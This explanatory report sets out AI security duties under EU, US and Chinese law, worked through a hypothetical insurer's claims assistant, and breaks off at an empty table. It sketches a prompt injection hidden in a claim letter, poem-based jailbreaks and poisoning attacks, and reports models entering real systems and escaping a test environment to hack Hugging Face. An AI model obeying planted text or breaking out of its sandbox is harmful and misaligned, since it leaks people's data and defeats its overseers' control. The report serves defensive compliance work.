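# Security obligations for AI systems: preventing misuse of sensitive data and powerful capabilities

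## What needs protecting, from whom, and by whom

AI security is the branch of computer security that deals with chatbots and other systems built on machine-learning models, which produce text, forecasts or decisions from patterns in their training data. These systems are worth attacking or abusing because they often hold or can reach sensitive data, meaning personal, confidential or security-relevant information whose exposure harms someone. Some can also do things that would be dangerous if misused, such as finding flaws in other people's software. The duty to prevent both kinds of misuse comes partly from law and partly from standards, contracts and promises. It differs for the company that trains a model, the company that uses the model in its business and the person who types questions into it.

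A health insurer with members in the United States and the European Union might offer a claims assistant that answers members' questions about their claims and summarizes files for claims staff. The assistant can read members' medical records and send email. It uses a hosted model, meaning one that an AI company runs on its own servers. The insurer pays for access to the model and did not train it.

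When a member asks why a claim failed, the insurer's software sends the model the question and a list of available tools. The model returns a specially formatted request, such as one for the member's file. The software fetches the file and passes it to the model, and the loop repeats until the model produces an answer. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) describes this loop as the usual design of an agent, an AI system that takes actions through tools. Every record fetched this way goes to the AI company's servers.

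### The data and the functions at stake

Sensitive data appears in training sets, stored conversations and the files that a company connects to a model. Training sets contain too much text from web pages, books and other sources for anyone to read in full. A model may retain pieces of this text (known as memorisation), which a user can later extract.

Stored chatbot conversations are a newer kind of record, and an unusually frank one. Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 American users of ChatGPT, of whom 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, above email and social media posts. Nearly half had nonetheless discussed their health with a chatbot, and more than a third their finances. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, points out that chatbots are not bound by anything like the professional secrecy that protects what a patient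 tells a doctor. Developers' systems can also infer sensitive facts that users never state. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, describes a hypothetical but plausible case in which a person asks for low-sugar recipes and the developer's systems infer a health problem. The person then sees advertisements for medication, and the inference may end up with an insurance company.

Connected files increase the risk because an assistant has to read them to be useful. Rescorla contrasts this with email. A bank usually emails a customer only a notice that a statement is ready, and the customer logs in to the bank to see it, so the email company never holds the statement. But an AI agent that helps with the customer's finances needs the statement itself.

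An AI system's capabilities also need protecting. Dangerous knowledge is the clearest example. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, relays a US official's account that a model from the AI company Anthropic found vulnerabilities in classified government systems during an authorised exercise. A hostile intelligence service could have exploited the same flaws. Access to tools needs protecting because it lets a system take actions as well as produce text. For example, anyone who steers the insurer's assistant can send email in the insurer's name.

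The model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, also need protecting. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's filters, and Rescorla considers it relatively straightforward to retrain current models to stop refusing harmful requests.

A claims assistant doesn't need to write attack code, but the general-purpose model behind it may well be able to. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires developers to manage the risk from such "superfluous functionalities".

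### Four kinds of misuser

The developer and its staff, the deployer (the organisation that puts the system into use, here the insurer), users, and intruders might all misuse the data or capabilities. Some mean harm, but many are only careless or curious, and their motive makes little difference to the member whose records leak.

The developer of a hosted model receives everything users type into it. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) describes a project in which OpenAI pays contractors to read real chats and rate the replies. The contractors see no usernames, but they can see a summary of what ChatGPT has stored about the user, which sometimes indicates where that person may live. OpenAI says a filter removes personal information first, but acknowledges on its page about the filter that it can miss uncommon identifiers. According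 to Fortune (2025), contractors for Meta came across real names, phone numbers and email addresses in users' chats.

Staff can also mishandle the developer's own secrets. In October 2026, OpenAI parted ways with three researchers who it said had broken its rules on confidential material (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*).

A developer can accidentally let a model use powerful capabilities against real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four security tests in which Claude models ran without their usual cyber safeguards. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet, and they entered the systems of real organisations. Alspach's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (2026)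 describes the first three incidents Anthropic disclosed: one model reached a production database, another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third scanned roughly 9,000 targets.

A deployer can misuse data just by looking at it. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Know Your Secrets* (2026) lists workplace tools among the ways other people can see a user's chats. A deployer may also store data insecurely. In January 2026, Chat & Ask AI, an app that runs on several models, left its records so exposed that one person could access over 300 million chats from at least half of its 50 million users, according to Make Tech Easier's *Think Your AI Chats Are Private?*. The deployer also decides who can use powerful functions. Rescorla gives the example of the social network X, which built in the image generator Grok without effective restrictions on explicit imagery.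 Users then turned ordinary photographs of other people into sexual images on a large scale.

Users can give away access they have no right to share. Cyberpresso's *An Accenture Contractor Reportedly Let a Personal Claude Agent Loose* relays a WIRED report that a contractor on a secure Pentagon system gave work credentials to a personal AI agent, which ran for two months and appears to have sent passwords and a network map to an outside website. Accenture disputes this, saying it investigated the allegations and found them without merit. Smaller mistakes are common. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats* reports that a researcher found more than 130,000 chatbot conversations that had ended up on the Internet Archive partly because of users' own sharing settings. Other users deliberately seek help that models are meant to refuse. Rescorla cites an experiment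 in which researchers overcame the refusals of a variety of models by rewriting the request as a poem.

Intruders are the most familiar threat, and health data is a familiar target. In June 2026 Xsolis, which supplies an AI platform to American healthcare, confirmed a breach affecting 1.4 million people. *US healthcare AI platform Xsolis confirms data breach* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the thieves took Social Security numbers and health insurance information. Two months later, *DentaQuest breach exposes data of 15M people, a record this year* (Hughes, 2026) reported a far larger loss at a dental and vision benefits administrator. The DentaQuest breach was not specific to AI, but it suggests how valuable an insurer's files are to criminals. An intruder at an AI company might target the model's weights instead.

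Courts fit none of these categories, but they can also compel access to the data. Rescorla notes that a US court ordered OpenAI to disclose over 20 million chat logs in its litigation with the New York Times. The only security measure that protects data from a lawful order is not having kept it.

For the insurer, the pairings look like this (a dash marks one of little practical weight):

| Asset | Developer and its staff | Insurer as deployer | Users (members, claims staff) | Intruders |
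|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records | Read what the assistant sends to the model | Reuse records for purposes members never accepted | Coax out another member's file | Steal records in bulk |
| Stored conversations | Review them or train on them | Search them to monitor members or staff | Share them publicly by mistake | Copy them from either company |
| Email tool | – | Give it wider reach than claims work needs | Send records outside the company | Plant text that triggers an email |
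| The model's general abilities | Test them without proper isolation | Leave them open to anyone who logs in | Get help with fraud or hacking | Use them through a stolen account |
| Model weights | Leak or take a copy | – | Imitate the model through mass querying | Steal a copy |

### Who can fix what

A developer trains a model or builds an AI system and supplies it to others. EU law calls the developer a "provider". A deployer uses the system in its own work or offers it to customers, and is roughly equivalent to ETSI's "System Operator". ETSI also names data custodians, who control permissions and set data policies, and end-users, who may be employees or consumers.

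One company can hold several of these roles. The insurer, for example, rents the model but wrote the software around it. Under the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), an organisation that only uses other companies' AI components is probably a System Operator, while one that creates an AI system for in-house use is probably a Developer. The insurer has done some of each, so although it is primarily a deployer, its compliance staff should also attend to the developer's duties.

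In practice, the chain includes more than three parties. Rescorla counts at least five even in simple software that transcribes a medical visit: the patient, the health care provider, the transcription company, the model's developer and the supplier of the records system. The patient has no dealings with the transcription company, and the insurer's members are in much the same position with the AI company.

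Each party controls only part of this chain. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, guard the weights, and decide how long to keep conversations and who may read them. But it cannot know that this particular customer has connected the model to an email account. The insurer can decide which records the assistant opens and where its email may go, and it can log what the assistant does. It cannot retrain the model or see what happens inside the developer's company. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that some OpenAI staff raised concerns internally about the company's security practices even before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Customers could not see those discussions. Members and claims staff control little beyond what they type and share and which passwords they hand over.

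ETSI requires developers to tell System Operators about any threat they find but cannot resolve, and System Operators must then tell end-users. Developers must also supply security patches where possible, and they should share their test results. These measures are sensible, but they depend heavily on the developer's candour. ETSI also requires deployers to carry out due diligence on outside suppliers, but Rescorla says customers have no real way of verifying what happens to their data once they have sent it to a hosted service.

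### When a model reads data as instructions

Much of this is ordinary computer security. Crichton, Reddy and Ji (2026) stress in *Operationalizing AI Guidance* that AI models are fundamentally software systems, and that organisations should adapt their existing practices before inventing new ones. Encryption and access limits protect a database of medical records whether or not a chatbot is connected to it, but these measures do not address one weakness specific to language models.

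Conventional software keeps instructions separate from data. When it fails to, attackers can use SQL injection, typing a database command into a web form so that the database executes it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance so that the database never treats the visitor's text as part of it. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* why language models have no equivalent defence. A model receives the operator's instructions and the material to be processed as one run of text, and predicts what comes next. Labels can mark the two parts, but nothing in the model's workings enforces the boundary between them.

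Suppose a fraudster submits a claim with a letter attached, and the letter contains a line in white type telling the assistant to email the member's full file to an outside address. The fraudster doesn't need a password or a break-in, because the assistant already has every permission it needs. This attack is called prompt injection. Security engineers call a privileged program that an outsider tricks into acting on the outsider's behalf a confused deputy, and David C regards language models as "inherently confusable". On this view, developers can make the attack harder but may never eliminate it, so a deployer has to limit what a fooled assistant could do. If the remaining risk is intolerable, David C advises that the task may not suit a language model.

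Testing an AI model before launch provides less assurance than testing conventional software, because a clean result shows little about cases that were not tried. As Rescorla notes, a model may respond differently to the same input on two occasions. A small change of wording can also produce behaviour that no test revealed.

### Where an obligation comes from

Crichton and colleagues collected 52 guidance documents on this, containing 7,741 recommendations that often overlap and sometimes conflict. The insurer needs to know how binding each document is before asking what it recommends.

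A statute binds a company whether or not the company agreed to it, and regulators or courts enforce it. It can also place a duty on one party in particular, as EU data protection law does. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held, in *EDPS v SRB*, that whoever collects personal data must tell people about its recipients at the time of collection, even if those recipients could not identify anyone. Constantin concludes that OpenAI owed its users that information however little its contractors could see. The case concerned an EU agency, so applying it to OpenAI is an inference, though a natural one.

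A harmonised standard is a European standard that gives those who follow it a presumption of compliance with a law once the EU cites the standard in its Official Journal. Companies may comply in another way, but they must then demonstrate compliance themselves. ETSI's document is a full European standard, which national standards bodies had to adopt by 30 September 2026, but it does not appear to be a harmonised one. Estonia's standards body, EVS, publishes the same text as *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), and its catalogue entry shows "None" under directives or regulations. On that evidence, following the standard is good practice but carries no legal presumption of compliance.

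Voluntary codes can look stricter than they are. The UK government's code uses "shall" throughout, but defines the word as a requirement "for the voluntary Code", so its requirements bind only those who adopt it. A voluntary code can still become the basis for a formal standard over time. ETSI built its standard on the UK code, often in identical words, and Wired-Gov reported that the government would update the code to match the standard.

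Contracts matter most where a deployer needs something specific from a supplier. If a standard recommends that developers help customers after a security incident, a contract can set a deadline in hours and a penalty for missing it. The UK government advises developers and deployers to make sure their agreements with cloud companies support the code's other requirements. The insurer can also use its contract with the AI company to settle whether the company may keep members' conversations, train on them or show them to contractors.

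Finally, a developer publishes its own policy voluntarily, but users may hold the company to it. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action in September 2026, alleging that OpenAI had misled them about how private their conversations were. The insurer has a similar exposure, whatever the outcome of that suit. Its privacy notice describes what happens to members' data, but some of that happens at another company, and the insurer cannot know whether the notice is true without information from that company. ETSI requires deployers to tell users where and how their data will be used, including any review by employees or partners, and requires an outside developer to give deployers the information they need to do so.

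## Security duties that apply to any AI developer or deployer

No single statute covers AI security. A company has to assemble its duties from data protection law, AI law, product law, the rules of its own industry and the law of each country where it has users. Five questions find most of them:

1. Does the system process personal data? If it handles data about people in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally requires "appropriate" security, whether or not the software involves AI.
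2. Does the EU AI Act class the intended use as high-risk? If so, the developer must build the system to withstand attack, and the deployer must supervise it.
3. Does the company supply software in the EU as a product, such as a phone app? The Cyber Resilience Act covers most of these.
4. Does the company work in a regulated sector? Banks and insurers have one EU security law (DORA), while hospitals, energy companies and cloud providers have another (NIS2).
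5. Where else are the users? The United States and China have their own rules.

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) confirmed that the AI Act does not change the GDPR, so a company must still fully protect the personal data in its AI system even if the system is not high-risk.

A technology company may also belong to a regulated sector without realizing it. Insurance Journal's *AI Financial Services Trigger Regulation Warning From UK Watchdog* (2026) reports that a British regulator warned that technology companies must consider whether their AI agents are offering regulated financial services. A developer should therefore ask the fourth question about both its own business and what its agent does for customers. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have further duties, regardless of how their customers use the models.

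### What "appropriate" means for personal data

Article 32 of the GDPR requires security measures appropriate to the risk. To decide what is appropriate, a company weighs the state of the art, the cost of the measures, the nature and purpose of the processing, and the likelihood and severity of harm to people. The article suggests but does not always require encryption, replacing names with codes (pseudonymisation), the ability to restore data after a failure, and regular testing of the measures.

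The duty applies to both the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, and the processor, which handles data on the controller's behalf. The health insurer with the claims assistant is a controller, and the AI company is its processor, at least as long as it uses members' records only to answer the insurer's requests. Health data is a special category under the GDPR, so the insurer needs stronger security than a shop whose chatbot recommends shoes.

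In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice explained how judges should apply the test, in a case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency that exposed data on millions of people. It held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that the security was inadequate. Judges must compare the actual measures with the actual risks, and the controller must prove that its measures were appropriate. An insurer that chose its safeguards sensibly but kept no record of its reasons could have trouble proving this.

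Regulators have explained what this means for AI mostly through guidance. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of getting that data back out, on purpose or by accident, is insignificant. If a model fails this test, its weights contain personal data, so Article 32 seems to protect them much as it protects a customer database. Britain's data protection regulator, which applies the same wording in UK law, advises AI teams to document every movement of personal data between systems and to delete intermediate files once they no longer need them. It also describes attacks a company should consider, such as membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

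This guidance helps identify which attacks to consider, but it gives little indication of how much protection is enough. Enforcement has not made this clear either. Italy's regulator temporarily blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, shortly after a bug exposed some users' conversations and payment details, but the regulator's objections were mainly about transparency, the legal basis for training and the lack of age checks.

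### High-risk uses under the AI Act

The AI Act classes a system as high-risk in one of two ways. The European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) describes the "product safety route", for AI that serves as a safety component of a regulated product. The other route covers uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as ranking job applicants, scoring people's credit and pricing health insurance. Because the classification depends on intended use, the same model can be part of a high-risk system at one company but not at another.

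A system on the Annex III list can still avoid being classified as high-risk if it performs only a narrow procedural task. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give the example of a tool that schedules job interviews. A developer relying on this exception must document its reasoning before launch, and authorities can ask to see it. The exception is never available for a system that profiles people.

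The developer's security duties are in Article 15. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, a high-risk system must resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". Where appropriate, the developer must also take measures against five problems specific to AI. For a system that prices health insurance, they might look like this:

- Data poisoning: someone slips false records into the training data so that the model underprices a certain kind of applicant.
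- Model poisoning: the developer builds on a pre-trained model that someone has already tampered with.
- Adversarial examples: an applicant words a form so that the model misjudges the risk.
- Confidentiality attacks: an outsider queries the model repeatedly to learn whose medical history it was trained on.
- Model flaws: the model has a weakness of its own that an attacker can exploit.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that a model that passed its tests can still fail when someone alters the input. Article 15 of the Act allows for this by calling for measures to detect, respond to and resolve attacks as well as prevent them. Detection and response are useful against weaknesses such as prompt injection, which developers may never eliminate.

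The article does not name prompt injection. A fraudster who hides instructions in a claim letter is fairly clearly an unauthorised third party, so the general wording covers that case. The wording less clearly covers a member who logs in legitimately and prompts the system into revealing another member's file, although this could count as a confidentiality attack.

Deployers have more procedural duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer of a high-risk system must:

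- follow the developer's instructions for use;
- assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to exercise it;
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the system, and suspend it and alert the developer and the authorities if it may present a risk;
- keep the system's logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them;
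- tell people when the system makes or assists decisions about them.

Few of these duties are security measures in themselves, so much depends on the developer's instructions. An instruction such as "do not connect this system to outbound email" turns good advice into a legal obligation for the deployer, while vague instructions leave the deployer with little to comply with.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

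None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus delayed their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers delayed them mainly because the technical standards were late and many countries had not set up supervisory authorities. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Compliance staff should check that they are reading the current text. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks each addition and deletion.

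Systems already in use when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly, although developers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption covers a whole type of system, so a developer that lawfully sold one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical ones, which rewards companies for launching early. The exemption may not last long for a system built on a hosted model, because AI companies replace their models often. A new model could well count as a significant change, though the Omnibus does not settle whether it does.

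The amendment also strengthens the position of companies that build high-risk systems on someone else's model. Such a company and its supplier must agree in writing what information, technical access and help the supplier will provide. The article now names AI models, and authorities can fine companies that ignore it.

Another change allows companies to use health data, ethnicity and other special categories of data to check an AI system for bias, but only if they pseudonymise the data, control and document access to it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. No other party may receive or access it. An insurer would therefore struggle to justify running such a check on a hosted model, because the records would go to the AI company's servers.

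Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers general-purpose image generators as well as purpose-built "nudification" apps if such images are a foreseeable result and the developer lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

### Products, critical services and finance

The Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", which include phone apps, desktop software and connected devices. Manufacturers must design these products securely, ship them without known exploitable vulnerabilities and supply security updates. They have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, and most of the other duties start on 11 December 2027. The European Commission has published guidance to help companies of all sizes implement the Act (*Commission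 publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*).

If a high-risk AI system covered by the Cyber Resilience Act meets that Act's essential requirements, the Omnibus confirms that it also meets the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them. This does not extend to accuracy or to robustness against ordinary errors. A developer that relies on this provision should also check that its declaration addresses threats like data poisoning, which a conventional software assessment might overlook.

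A model that customers reach only over the internet is usually a service rather than a product, so the EU's NIS2 directive is more likely to matter. NIS2 covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health, banking and digital infrastructure, including cloud computing. It requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures in ten areas, including incident handling, access control, encryption and supplier security, and makes senior management responsible for approving them. EU countries had to write NIS2 into national law by October 2024, but many were late, so a company has to check the law in each country where it operates.

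The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to most of the financial sector since 17 January 2025. It covers insurers, which are not on the NIS2 list. DORA requires a financial company to manage its technology suppliers' risks as well as its own, and a hosted model very probably counts as a technology service under the act. The insurer must enter the AI company in a register of suppliers. Their contract must state where the AI company will process the data, how it will protect the data and how the insurer can get the data back. If the service supports a critical or important function, as claims handling probably is, the insurer also needs rights to inspect and audit the supplier and a plan for leaving it. For insurers, these requirements partly answer Rescorla's complaint that customers cannot verify what a hosted service does with their data, provided the insurers have the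 bargaining power to get these terms and then use them.

The Actuarial Association of Europe's *EC Consultation on High Risk AI Systems* (2025) argues that existing controls under DORA, the GDPR and insurance law already deliver many of the AI Act's outcomes, and asks regulators to avoid duplication. The Act already avoids some. Under Article 26, a financial institution that follows its sector's governance rules also meets its duty to monitor a high-risk system, and it can keep the logs with its other regulatory records. In 2026, lawmakers created a broader way to waive overlapping requirements, but they limited it to AI in regulated products, so an insurer that builds its own pricing system still has to meet Article 15 in full.

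### The United States and China

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices security mainly through a 1914 statute against unfair or deceptive business practices. A company can violate the statute by promising more privacy than it provides, or by exposing customers to substantial harm they cannot reasonably avoid.

In 2023, the FTC alleged that Ring, a maker of home security cameras, had let employees and contractors watch customers' private videos and had used videos to train its algorithms without consent. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million and to delete the models and algorithms it had derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed. Losing a model may hurt an AI developer more than the payment.

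The FTC has less power over insurance, which Congress left largely to the states. For an American health insurer, the main federal security law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). Its Security Rule requires insurers, hospitals and doctors to analyse the risks to electronic medical records and adopt "reasonable and appropriate" safeguards. An AI company that handles these records for an insurer becomes a "business associate". It must sign a contract limiting how it uses the data, and the Security Rule then binds it directly. If the company will not sign, the insurer cannot lawfully send it members' records. A member who pastes those records into a consumer chatbot loses HIPAA's protection, though FTC enforcement and state privacy laws may still help.

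China's interim measures on generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer these services to the public in mainland China and exempt those that only use the technology internally. Providers must train on lawfully obtained data, protect what users type and avoid collecting personal information they do not need. Services that could influence public opinion also need a government security assessment.

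China's amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. Its new article on AI mostly commits the state to support research and strengthen security supervision. The law's higher fines are more likely to affect companies, and now reach 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for the most serious security failures. ifeng's "China fits AI with a 'safety valve'" (November 2026) reports that the country's economic planning agency will speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, but this announcement does not yet oblige companies to do anything.

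### Is "appropriate" too vague to follow?

The main security duty in the GDPR, the AI Act, NIS2 and HIPAA depends on the word "appropriate". One objection is that a company cannot tell in advance whether it has complied, because a regulator could decide in hindsight, after a breach, that its safeguards were not enough.

This objection has had mixed results in American courts. The hotel company Wyndham argued that the FTC had never told it what security the law required. A federal appeals court rejected the argument in 2015, holding that Wyndham could have foreseen that its practices might fail a cost-benefit test. In 2018 another appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring LabMD, a medical laboratory, to set up a "reasonable" security programme, because the order did not specify what the laboratory had to do. The two decisions are compatible, because a general standard may be clear enough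 for a court to find past security inadequate but too vague to tell a company what it must do.

Companies bound by the AI Act have a stronger case because they are still waiting for most of the promised detail. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for technical standards in 2023, and the European Parliament records that they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Lawmakers acknowledged the problem when they postponed the high-risk rules.

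Defenders of broad wording reply that fixed rules go out of date. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, the year before the term "prompt injection" came into use. A closed list of attacks written then would have omitted what is now one of the main threats to AI agents, whereas the general wording of Article 15 covers most of it. Fixed rules can also miss their purpose. In 2024 a Chinese standards committee advised developers to reject any source of training data in which more than 5% of the material was illegal or harmful. Developers can easily check that figure, but it offers little protection against an attacker who plants a few carefully written documents.

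On balance, the reply justifies a broad duty but not a lack of detail about how to meet it. The 2026 ban on sexual deepfakes combines a broad duty with such detail. In the explanatory text of the Omnibus, lawmakers list possible safeguards, such as refusal training, output filters and abuse detection. They consider a developer's measures adequate if these match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. Developers get concrete options and a result to aim for, and regulators can update their view of the state of the art without a new law.

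The vagueness also matters less for basic security than for problems specific to AI. Few security professionals would defend storing medical records unencrypted or letting a whole department share one password, but they might reasonably disagree about how many times a developer should try to extract training data from a model before declaring it safe. A company can settle the basics now and spend its effort documenting its reasoning about the harder questions.

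### The insurer's two answers

Suppose the insurer uses its assistant to handle claims and is also considering an AI system to price policies. The five questions give these answers:

| Question | Handling claims | Pricing policies |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data? | Yes, including health data | Yes, including health data |
| High-risk under the AI Act? | No, under the draft guidelines | Yes, with duties from 2 December 2027 |
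| Product supplied in the EU? | Possibly, if members use an app | Probably not, if only staff use it |
| Regulated sector? | Yes, DORA | Yes, DORA |
| Users elsewhere? | United States: HIPAA and state insurance law | United States: HIPAA and state insurance law |

Only the AI Act answer changes substantially. Annex III lists risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. The European Commission's draft guidelines define risk assessment as evaluating a person's risk profile to decide whether to offer, refuse or revoke cover, or to set its terms. They exclude claims management from this category, even when the system checks whether a claim is valid or calculates the payout. Motor and home insurance are also outside it.

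The line is open to criticism because, for a member with a large hospital bill, a wrongly rejected claim can be as damaging as a high premium, and the Commission acknowledges that claims systems may affect how people enjoy their insurance. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page also listed the guidelines as a draft open for comment until 23 July 2026, so the insurer should check for a final version before relying on them. A public health insurer has a further reason for caution, because the European Commission's *Essential Services* page describes a separate high-risk category for systems that decide whether authorities grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits, which could include some public insurers' claims decisions.

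The insurer's role may change along with the classification. If it buys a finished pricing system, it is a deployer and follows Article 26. If it builds one on a hosted model, it is also the provider, and Article 15 applies too. Either way, as a deployer it must assess the pricing system's effects on people's fundamental rights before first using it. It can refer to its existing GDPR assessment where the two overlap.

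The assistant could also become high-risk without the insurer buying or building anything. It already summarises members' files, so an underwriter might start asking it which members look expensive to renew. If the insurer adopts this as one of the assistant's purposes, the whole assistant becomes high-risk, because the Commission's draft does not require pricing or risk assessment to be a system's only purpose. The insurer would also become its provider. It might not be able to count on the AI company's help, since the Omnibus releases an original provider from its duty to cooperate if that provider clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The insurer should therefore read the AI company's terms before expanding the assistant's use, block underwriters' access to the claims assistant, and keep any pricing tool as a separate system.

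## Additional duties for developers of the most capable models

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have each written rules for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. These developers may include the AI company that supplies the insurer. Lawmakers were concerned about larger disasters than a leak of medical records, such as someone using a model to help build a biological weapon or attack a power grid.

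The insurer does not take on these duties by using such a model. Fine-tuning the model (training it further on the insurer's own examples) is very unlikely to change that in the EU. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies another developer's model generally becomes a provider only if the extra training uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

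### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this once training has taken more than 10^25 operations (single additions or multiplications). The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will, and can try to show that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on its capabilities.

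Article 55 requires the developer of a systemic-risk model to:

- evaluate the model, including by having testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, release and use;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

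"Adequate" is as vague as the GDPR's "appropriate", but it refers to a level of protection, so a developer with poor security is in breach even if it describes that security honestly.

The EU Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out these duties in more detail. Its safety and security chapter applies only to systemic-risk models. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who led the drafting call the Code a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. Compliance with Article 55 is mandatory, but developers can rely on the Code to demonstrate it until a harmonised standard exists. Developers who do not follow the Code must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means. Following the Code does not create the legal presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would.

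The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and no major Chinese developer was on the list. Article 55 binds all of these companies, whether or not they signed, if they put a systemic-risk model on the EU market.

### How a risk assessment can stop a release

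Signatories write a framework setting out how they will manage systemic risk, and then take each model through a process that can end in a decision not to release it:

1. Identify the risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.
2. Analyse each risk by testing the model, working out how harm could come about, and estimating its likelihood and severity.
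3. Compare the results with limits in the framework. For the four compulsory risks, these are tiers of measurable capability, at least one of which the model has not yet reached. The developer must add a safety margin.
4. Proceed only if each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. Otherwise the developer must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

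Suppose a developer's highest tier for cyberattacks covers models that can break into a well-defended company network unaided. In tests, a new model completes every stage of such an attack except the last. The safety margin has to allow for abilities the testers may have missed, so the developer cannot simply record that the model fell short. The developer might offer the model only to vetted security firms, filter everyone else's requests and guard the weights more closely. It then has to reassess the risk with those measures in place. If people can still get round the filters easily, the model should not be released.

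The same condition applies to further development and to the developer's own use of the model, so a bad result could in principle halt training.

Developers choose their own tiers, which is the weak point because a company keen to release a model could set the unacceptable tier very high. The company must justify its choice, give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of confirming it, and submit a report before launch explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable. But it does not need the AI Office's approval to launch. The duty not to proceed therefore has force only if officials read these documents critically and act on them.

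The European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among the Commission's enforcement actions. The Commission can also order a developer to add safeguards, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. By early December 2026 there appeared to be no public record of a fine or recall under these powers. Four months is a short time for an investigation, but staffing may also be a constraint. In 2025 the Code's lead drafters urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and to recruit technical experts faster.

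The EU rules may also miss models that a developer has not released. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue. It also reports that Europe's rules may not cover the model OpenAI blames. A likely reason is that the Act's duties mostly apply to models on the EU market, but a model can do damage before it gets there. The Code asks signatories to manage risk during development, though, which may narrow the gap for them.

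### Three state laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025, followed by New York's RAISE Act that December and Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026. All three concern "catastrophic risk". Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

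| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
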